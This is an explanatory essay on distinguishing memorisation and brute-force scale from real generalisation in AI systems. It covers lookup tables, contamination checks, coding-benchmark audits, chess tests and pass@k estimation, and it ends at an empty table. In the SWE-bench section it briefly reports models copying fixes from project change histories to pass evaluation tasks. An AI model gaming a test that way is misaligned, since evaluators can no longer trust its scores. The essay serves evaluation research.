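# Brute-force scale and conceptual generalisation in AI systems: how to tell them apart and measure both

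## Two ways to get many answers right, and what each predicts

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can answer many questions correctly in two different ways. *Brute-force scale* means getting answers right through more stored cases, more training data, or more attempts when answering. *Conceptual generalisation* means getting answers right, including on unfamiliar cases, by applying a small set of rules or ideas. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about the difference since the 1950s. It matters in practice because two systems can earn the same score on the same exam, yet one may fail when the questions change or turn out to cost far more per answer.

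A *model* is the part of an AI system that turns an input into an output. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of values (parameters) that training adjusts. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe the usual training loop: a model with random parameters makes a prediction about an example, a loss function scores the error, a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters, and the process repeats. The examples make up the *training data*. A language model predicts the next item in a piece of text, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. Engineers then test the model on examples they have kept back, the held-out test set, to check that it has done more than memorise.

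A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It works as intended only if the questions are new to the models. *Contamination* is the presence of benchmark questions, or close variants of them, in the training data.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and draws one, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. Drawing answers this way is called *sampling*. A *verifier* is anything that can check an answer automatically, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics. With enough samples and a verifier, even random guessing can score well. A program that answers every sum of two three-digit numbers with a random whole number from 0 to 1,998 is right about 0.05% of the time. With 10,000 guesses and a verifier to pick out the right one, it succeeds 99.3% of the time.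 The probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct is called *pass@k*, so these figures are the program's pass@1 and pass@10,000. *Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one of many attempts is correct.

*Test-time compute* is computing used while answering rather than while training, such as the 10,000 guesses. The *harness* is the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes, carries out its actions and often runs the retries. A published score reflects the model, the harness and the test-time compute together, even when the headline names only the model.

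### Adding three-digit numbers

A system can add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 by looking up the answer in a table. There are 1,000 choices for each number, so the table has 1,000,000 entries.

Column addition starts from the right. For 478 + 356, 8 and 6 make 14, so you write 4 and carry 1. Then 7, 5 and the carried 1 make 13, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8, and the answer is 834. You only have to memorise the result for each pair of digits with a carry of 0 or 1, which comes to 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and the instruction to move one column to the left.

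At four digits the table grows to 100 million entries, and the million old ones don't help with 4,781 + 3,562. Column addition needs no new cases because the same steps work for one more column.

Suppose an examiner sets 500 three-digit sums. The full table and the column method both score 500. A table with a tenth of its entries missing scores about 450, as might a slightly careless pupil who can add. If the examiner switches to numbers from 1,000 upwards, both tables score zero and the column method still scores 500.

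In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque took this contrast to a scale where the lookup table would be impossible to build. He imagined a person who cannot add using a book to sum twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A lists every answer and needs 10^200 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Book B contains a 10 × 10 table and four short procedures, and is about as thick as a pamphlet. If Book A were cut to 10^20 entries, a size someone could conceivably build, the chance that it included a randomly chosen question would be one in 10^180.

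Levesque also observed that the size of the table does not determine whether a procedure is adding or only looking up answers. His Book C stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, all 10^20 of them, and its procedure adds the list of twenty by looking up one pair after another and handling the carries. Levesque counts that as real addition, in a very large number base, because the procedure breaks the problem into parts and extends easily to longer lists. He would not call it adding if the same table were used to answer a single two-number question in one step. So finding a great deal of memorised material in a system does not by itself show that the system lacks a rule. An evaluator still needs to find out whether the procedure works on cases that are not stored.

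### Putting a number on it

*Description length* is the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to write down a rule and its exceptions. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the statistician Peter Grünwald gives its simplest form as L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis H and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D given H. The best hypothesis minimises this sum. His opening example is a 10,000-bit string made of 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print, while a string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

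The same accounting works for addition. Sums of two three-digit numbers run from 0 to 1,998, so each takes 11 bits, and the full table of a million sums takes 11 million bits. Column addition has 200 cases, each taking four bits for the digit and one for the carry, or 1,000 bits in total. Even with a generous 9,000 more bits for the instructions, the rule is about a thousandth of the length of the table. At four digits the table grows to 1.5 billion bits and the rule hardly changes.

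A pupil who adds each column but never carries is right only when neither the units nor the tens add up to ten or more, which is true of 30.25% of the pairs. The pupil's rule is even shorter than the correct one, but it leaves 697,500 exceptions. Marking the exceptions takes one bit for each of the million pairs, and writing out their correct answers takes 11 bits each. The total is about 8.7 million bits, only a fifth less than the full table.

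Grünwald acknowledges that the length of a hypothesis depends on the language used to write it, and that no program can find the shortest description of every possible string. Counting a trained network's parameters doesn't give its description length either. Description length works best as a measure when the solution is itself text, such as a program.

It does explain why short rules tend to work on new data. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass exactly through any n data points, but it typically does badly on new points from the same source because it has fitted the accidents of the sample along with the pattern. Many machine-learning researchers use this reasoning when they treat low error on held-out data as a sign of understanding. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it the compression hypothesis, which holds that a model that predicts unseen data well must have found dense summaries of the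 regularities instead of storing examples. The inference is sound for a pure table, which has no answer for a missing entry, but much weaker for the mixed cases discussed later.

### Block's table and Shieber's reply

The classic setting for asking whether a table of stored answers could pass any test is the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine with a complete dictionary of responses would pass without matching anyone's idea of thinking. The philosopher Ned Block developed this point into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981.

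Suppose the test lasts an hour. Only finitely many typed conversations fit into that time, so a large team of programmers could list every one in which the machine's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what a particular person would say. When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second line. After each further message from the judge, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. The machine therefore gives a sensible answer whatever the judge types. Yet Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability at chess. Block concludes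 that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it.

Block calculated that if there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour of conversation contains a hundred of them, the list has 10^1500 entries. He replied that the size did not matter because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible. That seems right for definitions, but people who test actual machines have a different problem. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) accepts Block's logical point and asks what a test can establish about a machine that has to fit inside the universe.

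His answer has two parts, the first of which is about sampling. A system's score on randomly chosen questions estimates the share of all possible questions it can answer, just as the share of random darts that land on red estimates how much of a board is red. If an examiner draws k questions at random, a system that can answer fewer than half of all possible questions has a chance below e^(−k/16) of scoring above three-quarters. That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A good score on a fair sample is therefore strong evidence of a general capacity.

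The other part is about storage. A table that covers any fixed share of all possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber puts the capacity of the universe at no more than 10^200 bits, a deliberately huge overestimate, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is only about 670. English carries roughly one bit per character, so the table reaches this capacity at about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), allows for the time a signal takes to cross the store, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. For a store one mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

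This argument rules out the complete table. It applies less well to an ordinary benchmark, because both parts depend on drawing questions from the whole space of possibilities. A benchmark of 500 published questions covers a small part of that space, and its answer key fits on a few pages. Shieber describes the same failure as the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics the program can handle and the transcript convinces everyone who reads it. Block had suggested a hybrid that combines a modest stock of stored conversations with a set of tricks. He conceded that the tricks only postpone the explosion in size, but postponing it may be enough to get through a test of realistic length.

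Besides recording a score, an evaluator therefore has to test the system on cases it could not have covered in advance and count the storage, data, attempts and computing time it used. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the reason for counting these resources. If a compact, efficient program converses well, its small size is a mystery unless it contains something like abstract concepts and a capacity to reason, whereas an astronomically large table that converses equally well needs no such explanation. Block would answer that a condition on resources already gives up on judging by behaviour alone, which is true but acceptable for an evaluator.

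The number of steps a method takes matters even when the method is perfectly general. The essay *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* (LLM stands for large language model) imagines a world in which investors pour money into machines that sort lists by inserting one item at a time. Sceptics keep naming a length the machines will never manage, and they are wrong each time because insertion works for any list. But the number of steps grows with the square of the length. A billion items take on the order of 10^18 steps, where a better algorithm takes about 3 × 10^10. The sceptics should have objected to the expense of running so many steps instead of claiming that the machines could never sort a longer list.

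### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrated the distinction with two students in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Both take up competitive programming, in which contestants race to solve set problems. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel picks the 100-hour student as the one who will have the better career, and Sutskever agrees. Sutskever says current models are like the 10,000-hour student "but even more", because their developers collect every contest problem in existence and then generate variations to train on.

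He was trying to explain why models that did very well on hard evaluations could still, when told about a bug in their code, replace it with a second bug and then bring back the first. Part of his explanation is that companies design training exercises with the evaluations in mind, probably without meaning to.

The comparison is an analogy from a conversation, and his claim that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" is one researcher's judgement of the systems of late 2025. He offers no measurement and doesn't say what the 100-hour student has, beyond calling it "it". The story is still useful for designing tests, because it shows that two students with similar contest results can be told apart by their practice records and by their performance on work unlike any contest. Skill gained per hour of practice is also close to what the AI researcher François Chollet means by intelligence.

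### Between the table and the rule

Most real systems will fall somewhere between a pure table and a pure rule, and several intermediate kinds are possible even in the addition example.

The pupil who never carries has a *partial rule*. It gives the right answer on 30% of three-digit sums, 17% of four-digit sums and about 0.5% of ten-digit sums. The decline is smooth, and every error involves a carry. An examiner who sorts the wrong answers by type can work out which part of the rule is missing, which is much more useful than the score.

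*Local heuristics* are shortcuts that each work on part of the problem. "To add 99, add 100 and take away one" is correct, but it covers only 1,999 of the million three-digit pairs, or about 0.2%. For four-digit pairs, the share is a tenth of that. A system with many hundreds of such tricks could do very well on three-digit sums it wasn't trained on, so a held-out test drawn from the same range will not expose it. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, worked this way in conversation. As Block describes it, the program ranked key words and had stock replies for each, so any remark about a father drew a question about the father. It fooled people in short exchanges, but rarely for long if they set out to explore it.

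A system can also use *search guided by concepts*. The random guesser of three-digit sums has 1,999 candidates to try. Suppose it first rounds 478 and 356 to the nearest ten and adds those to get 840. The true sum must be within 10 of that. Suppose it also knows that the last digit must be 4, since 8 and 6 make 14. Only 834 and 844 are left for a verifier to check. These two ideas remove the need for nearly all of the guesses, and they work as well for four-digit numbers as for three-digit ones. In Sutskever's example, chess players do something similar when they lose a piece and know that the position has gone wrong without playing the game to its end.

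Search with no such guidance can miss what is obvious when the problem is viewed as a whole. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* gives the example of trying to place 1,001 pigeons in 1,000 holes with at most one to a hole. A person can tell this is impossible by comparing the two numbers. General-purpose solvers of the time, given the problem as a logic formula, tried one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Faster hardware would not solve this, because mathematicians have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time on this formula.

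A single system may use all of these methods at once, and a trained network may add numbers by a method that no school teaches. The table's predictions are for pure types, so a real system will usually match one column on some tests and a different column on others. No single row is enough to identify the method, since different methods can produce the same result. Cutting the number of attempts, for example, affects stored cases and a compact rule identically. Having a compact rule for an old task is also weak evidence that a system can solve puzzles with new rules, because those require it to form a new rule from a few examples.

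| Test | Stored cases | Search with checking | Local heuristics | Compact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside items close to the training data | Score collapses on what is left | Little change while the verifier still applies | Score falls with distance from familiar cases | Little change |
| Cut the attempts or computing per question | No change | Score falls sharply | Little change | Little change, given time to run the rule |
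| Change the details, keep the idea | Wrong, often with the answer to the old question | Holds, at similar cost | Holds for some changes and fails for others | Holds |
| Make the problem larger | Fails beyond the stored range | Cost multiplies with each step up | Each shortcut covers a smaller share | Holds, and cost grows slowly |
| Read the solution as a program | A long list of cases | A loop over candidates with a check | A pile of special conditions | A short program with few exceptions |
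| Set puzzles whose rules are new | Fails | Succeeds where candidates are few and easy to check | Occasional success where an old trick fits | Succeeds only if the system can form a new rule |
| Set an unfamiliar game | Little progress without long exposure | Progress in proportion to moves tried | Quick gains, then a plateau | Few moves to learn, and the skill carries to later levels |
| Look inside the network | Separate traces for separate cases | Little to find if the harness does the searching | Many small mechanisms, each active on part of the range | One mechanism active across the whole range |
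| Examine a mathematical discovery | A result already in the literature | An example or construction that is easy to check | A known technique moved to a nearby problem | An idea that also settles other problems |

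## Checking how close the test lies to the training data

The full addition table and the column method both score 500 out of 500 when every question is already in the table. An evaluator therefore has to find out whether the test questions, or very similar ones, could have been in the training data before interpreting a score. The developers of most commercial models keep their training data secret, so the evidence is usually indirect.

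### Four ways to look for contamination

The most direct method is to search for the text of the questions. An evaluator can search the training data itself if the developer has published it, or the web if not. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects. They took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched for the opening words of each. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results and the correct answer appeared there too. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated.

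A search like this misses paraphrases and translations. It can also raise false alarms, since a page on the web may not be in a model's training data. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised scores by about four percentage points, but they got this figure by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, which produces a gain whether or not any model benefited.

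Another method is to use only questions written after the model's *training cutoff*, the date of the newest material in its training data. Several coding benchmarks keep adding recently reported bugs for this reason. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these collections stay small and cover a limited range of problems. They also become outdated, because the next model will have a later cutoff. And a question written after the cutoff may still be much the same as older ones in the training data.

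An evaluator can also keep the test private and release only the scores, but outsiders then have to take the scores on trust. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, which reported 73.1% on an internal coding test and disclosed nothing about what the test contained or who had vetted it. A private test also becomes less private with use, since running a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. A sensible compromise is to write a public set and a private set of questions to the same specification. If a model does much better on the public set, it has probably seen those questions before.

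The fourth method is to hide part of a test item and ask the model to fill it in, which requires neither the training data nor new questions. Reddy M and Karmakar tried two versions on the same 513 questions with six models released in 2024 and 2025. In one, they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the missing text. In the other, they hid one long word in the question. They flagged an item if the model reproduced at least half of the missing option or gave the exact missing word. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions, more than five times as many as the web search.

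They read the gap as memorisation that a web search can't detect. Some of it probably is, but much of it could be guessing. A fluent reader can often supply a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Some MMLU questions ask whether each of two statements is true, and anyone who sees three of the four possible combinations can write out the fourth. The models reproduced a hidden option word for word only 14.2% of the time. That figure is more believable evidence of memorisation, though these easy cases inflate it too. The study needed a control group of freshly written questions to show how often a model supplies the missing text without having been trained on the item.

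One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, partly reproduced 76.6% of the hidden options but never reproduced an option or a word exactly, while the other five got at least half of the words exactly right. It also answered only 29% of a separate set of four-option questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that it had memorised the meaning of the questions without the wording. A test harness that misread its answers could produce a similar pattern, and only checking the raw output could rule that out.

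### Memorisation advantage in code models

Instead of asking whether a model can recite an item, an evaluator can alter the item slightly and see how suddenly the answers get worse. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used this approach to estimate what they call *memorisation advantage*, the difference between a model's performance on material it has seen and on similar material it hasn't. They tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. For tasks set in English, they made five rewordings of each prompt, each further from the original than the last. For tasks set in code, they gave random names to more and more of the variables. If P(k) is the model's average performance at level k of alteration, then

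sensitivity = the largest value of P(k) − P(k+1).

Suppose one model scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 on an item as the alterations grow. Its sensitivity is 0.56, the drop from the third score to the fourth. A second model that falls from 0.90 to 0.25 in equal steps has a sensitivity of 0.13. Both lose the same amount overall, but the sudden drop is what we would expect from a model that depends on the original wording.

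The clearest result was for StarCoder, which had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. Djiré and colleagues list APPS among StarCoder's training data, so the method detected a known case of exposure. They also list CodeContest, but StarCoder showed no comparable spike on that benchmark. Two known cases, one detected and one missed, are too few to establish how reliably the method detects exposure.

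More surprisingly, Djiré and colleagues found low sensitivities on two benchmarks that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data. Defects4J, a set of real bugs in Java projects, had sensitivities of 0.2 to 0.4, against 0.5 to 0.8 for the other bug-repair benchmarks. CVEFixes, which pairs security flaws with their repairs, stayed below 0.1 for every model. They take this as a sign of real generalisation, but also raise the possibility that a model trained on a great many copies of an item learns to tolerate small changes to it and still fails on anything further away.

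Even a model that has learned nothing can have a low sensitivity, because giving the same wrong answer at every level scores zero. A high sensitivity can mean that the model never knew the subject well enough to cope with a reworded question. The measure therefore works best for picking out unusual combinations of model and benchmark that deserve a closer look. The models tested were fairly small and mostly from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

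### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which had been a standard test of AI programming since the company released it in August 2024. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request, along with the code from before the change was made, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch works.

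OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if its author chose any other name. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest score possible without an unfair advantage would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

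The faulty tests make contamination worse, because a model trained on the original fix can supply the missing name. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the model's score. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the approximate version of Django, a web framework, that introduced it.

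OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, using up to 15 rounds to elicit details. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced specific code from the original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identification number, reproduced the task description and the exact code change. OpenAI did not publish how often such cases occurred.

Chen and colleagues measured recall by having human experts reveal each task description to a model piece by piece and check whether it produced details they hadn't yet shown it. Every model they tried showed some sign of recall on more than 65% of the tasks. That includes naming the right file, which a good programmer who knows the project might manage from a hint. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models produced parts of the actual patch or its tests, which is much harder to explain without recall. Rewriting the projects to disguise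 them also cut scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points, with no such drop on tasks newer than the models.

The leaderboards may still have ranked the models in the right order. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) examined a different coding benchmark and found that 25 of its 98 tasks had tests that depended on a name or path nobody could have inferred. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without one. Removing the affected tests changed the scores but left the ranking largely unchanged.

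OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With only about 70% of the tasks sound, the top model must have passed some of the broken ones, either because their tests were too lenient or because it had information it shouldn't have had.

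A model can also get such information from outside its training data. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after catching models copying fixes from the projects' change histories. The research group Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks network access before it runs SWE-bench Verified. Even so, its *SWE-bench Verified* results page now carries the label "Flawed".

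### Chess positions at three distances

All of these checks try to sort questions into seen and unseen. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used several levels of familiarity instead. Chess suits this because the rules never change, databases record which positions people reach, and a chess program can grade any move.

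The study used three sets of 500 chess positions. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players. The near positions came from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position, and none of them appeared in the database. The unfamiliar positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

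Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, evaluated the position before and after the move. The move's loss is the drop in evaluation, measured in pawns and capped at ten. An illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns. The table shows the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets.

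| Model | Familiar | Near | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.48 (62.8%) | 8.93 (82.4%) | 9.89 (95.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 1.75 (14.4%) | 5.14 (28.0%) | 8.49 (67.6%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.56 (3.0%) | 4.41 (21.0%) | 8.38 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.09 (0%) | 0.70 (0%) | 2.87 (12.4%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.14 (0.2%) | 2.07 (8.2%) | 7.29 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 0.35 (2.2%) | 4.34 (17.0%) | 8.30 (72.0%) |

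(The GPT rows use moves given as start and target squares, and the other two use standard chess notation.)

Every model played worse at each step away from familiar positions. Most of the progress between generations was also on familiar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss from a chosen move fell by about 68% on familiar positions, 14% on near ones and 1% on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar positions, the GPT models without extended reasoning did no better than random legal play, even when Pleiss and colleagues counted only the models' legal moves.

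The illegal moves are the strongest evidence. A good move may well be harder to find in a strange position, but a bishop moves the same way in every position. A system that had learned the rules in a general form should still play legally in a strange position, even if it plays badly.

Even this comparison is skewed by check, which rules out most moves. The side to move was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones, and positions in check accounted for between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves in the unfamiliar set. Excluding them shrinks the gradient but doesn't remove it. GPT-4o's illegal-move rate, for example, still rises from 32.7% on near positions to 51.7% on unfamiliar ones. In the unfamiliar set, 200 of Claude's 500 answers hit a length limit, and excluding those lowers its rate from 72.0% to 54.3%.

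When GPT-5 reasoned at moderate effort, working through intermediate steps before it answered, its illegal moves on unfamiliar positions fell from 65% to about 12%, and to 0.9% where it wasn't in check. It used about 3,400 tokens (short pieces of text) on a familiar position and 17,000 on an unfamiliar one. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. They note that, with reasoning, the average amount by which a move weakened the position went from 16 times as large on unfamiliar positions as on familiar ones to 25 times.

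That ratio is misleading. It rose because the average loss on familiar positions fell almost to zero, even though the gap between the two sets shrank from 7.8 pawns to 2.8. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and made no illegal moves, also had an average loss nearly 14 times higher on its worst set than on its best, so some of the ratio must come from harder positions. The results support the narrower conclusion that models that answered at once depended heavily on familiar positions, and that GPT-5 depended on them much less when it could work through a position before answering. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table, and nobody has measured human players on the same positions.

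### Two systems with the same average

The same approach works for any test whose questions an evaluator can put in order of distance from the training data. Suppose a test has 500 questions in five bands of 100, with band 1 closest to known training material and band 5 furthest from it. Systems A and B each answer 350 correctly, so both score 70%. Plotted by band, their percentages look like this:

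```
100 |  A
 90 |        A
 80 |  B           A
 70 |        B     B     B
 60 |                          B
 50 |                    A
 40 |
 30 |                          A
    +-------------------------------
       1     2     3     4     5
       near     distance      far
```

In a straight-line fit, A's score falls by 18 points per band and B's by 4. A buyer whose work resembles bands 1 and 2 should choose A, which gets 95% of those questions right, compared with 75% for B. For work like bands 4 and 5, B is much better, with 65% right compared with 40% for A.

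The shape of A's line doesn't prove that A relies on stored cases, because the distant questions may be harder. An evaluator can check by giving the same test to people who haven't prepared for it. If their scores also fall by 4 points per band, difficulty alone could account for B's decline but not for A's. Each band also needs enough questions to give a reliable score. With 100 questions in a band, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. With nine, the number that Reddy M and Karmakar took from each subject, the margin is about 30 points.

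The distance between a test and the training data is hard to measure. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that compared two sets of short Python problems with pretraining data. They found that performance on the most similar and least similar problems differed by 32% to 62.5%. When a model's training data is secret, the evaluator needs a substitute measure, such as how often a question's method appears in textbooks or public code.

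### An unseen question can still be easy

The database contained neither the near nor the unfamiliar chess positions, so a strict search would mark both sets as clean. Yet GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made illegal moves in 21% of the near positions and 65% of the unfamiliar ones. The near positions kept most of their pieces and many of the usual pawn structures, so patterns learned from ordinary openings still helped.

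A bug reported last week can also be close to the training data. Brand and Denain, who reviewed SWE-bench Verified for Epoch AI, describe its content as simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. If the new bug is in Django, a model may have read years of the project's code, documentation and arguments about earlier fixes. There are signs that models had seen data even from ARC, a family of puzzles that each have their own rule.

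Contamination doesn't show that a system lacks the rule, either. A pupil who has seen the exam paper and can add will score 500, and so will a pupil who has only memorised the answers. To tell them apart, the examiner has to change the numbers in the questions.

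## Counting the attempts and computing behind a score

Before changing the questions, an examiner needs to know how many answers each pupil handed in. A pupil who submits 100 answer sheets and keeps the best mark on each question has sat a much easier exam than one who submits a single sheet. AI scores often differ in the number of attempts behind them, and extra attempts are only one kind of brute-force scale that a score may not show.

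It helps to record three inputs to a score separately. *Training data* covers everything the system learned from, including the computing used to produce that data. *Attempts at test time* covers the samples, search and reasoning used on each question. *Human engineering* covers the work people did specifically for this kind of task, such as hand-written rules, special prompts and tools for choosing among answers. An evaluator can conclude little from a low figure for one input without knowing the other two.

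A chess program can search during play or learn from searches done beforehand. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined more than 100 million positions a second during play. It learned little from data, but its engineers built special chips and tuned its scoring of positions with the help of grandmasters. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained a neural network that plays very strong chess without looking ahead. It scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. Its training data contained billions of moves that the chess engine Stockfish had scored by searching.

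So the search still took place, but before the game. Someone who counted only the positions examined during play would call Deep Blue brute force and the network intuitive. Most games soon reach positions that nobody has played before, so the network must carry something over from the positions it trained on and can't be a lookup table. But the fact that it computes less during play isn't enough to show how much it carries over.

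### Estimating pass@k

Attempts are the easiest of the three to measure. If a system has probability p of answering a question correctly on one try, and the tries are independent, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An evaluator doesn't know p, but can estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the number c that are correct, and computing c/n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed that using c/n in place of p gives a pass@k estimate that is too low on average. Suppose one of ten samples is correct and we want pass@5. Using c/n gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. But if we pick five of the ten samples at random, the correct one is among them half the time, so the estimate should be 50%. The lower figure comes from treating the five picks as if we put each sample back before drawing the next.

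Their formula generalises the second calculation. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the samples, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If there are fewer than k wrong samples, every choice includes a correct one and the estimate is 1.

To check that this is right on average, note that the number of correct samples equals i with probability C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). The expected value of the fraction in the formula is therefore the sum, over i from 0 to n − k, of

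[C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i).

The three counting terms reduce to C(n − k, i). Taking (1 − p)^k outside leaves

(1 − p)^k × the sum of C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−k−i).

That sum adds the probabilities of every possible number of correct answers in n − k tries, so it equals 1. This leaves (1 − p)^k, the chance that k tries all fail.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. They applied the formula to each problem separately and then averaged the results. The order of these steps matters, as the next example shows.

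### Two systems and a guesser

System A solves the same 60% of the problems every time and never solves the rest. System B has a 1% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt.

| Attempts per problem | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 10 | 60% | 10% |
| 100 | 60% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 60% | over 99.9% |

B overtakes A at the 92nd attempt, so A is far ahead on a leaderboard that reports one attempt, and B is slightly ahead on one that reports 100. Someone who has no verifier and must pick one of B's answers at random will still be right 1% of the time, however many answers B produces. An evaluator who put A's average success rate of 0.6 into 1 − (1 − p)^k would get almost 100% for 100 attempts, when the true figure is 60%.

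A's flat line doesn't prove that A has a rule, because stored answers would produce the same line. The slope also depends partly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how varied the samples are. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts.

Every curve also needs a guessing baseline. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that AI researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess is right one time in 1,000, and 1,000 random guesses will include the right answer 63% of the time. A model that solves 63% of AIME problems within 1,000 attempts may therefore have done no better than chance.

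There are about 10^198 ways to type 100 characters. Even if a great many of them solved a given programming problem, random typing would effectively never find one. A model that writes a working program once in 10,000 tries has therefore already ruled out nearly all the possible strings.

### AlphaCode's million programs

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, used large amounts of all three resources. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained it on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on past contest problems that all predated the test problems. For each new problem, it generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++, with randomly chosen topic labels in the prompt to make the programs more varied.

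Contest rules penalise wrong submissions, so AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem. It ran all its programs on the example inputs in the problem statement and discarded those that gave the wrong output, which removed about 99% but could still leave thousands. A separate model then generated more inputs, and the system grouped programs that produced the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. Li and colleagues suggest that this worked because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

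| System | Training data | Test time | Human engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
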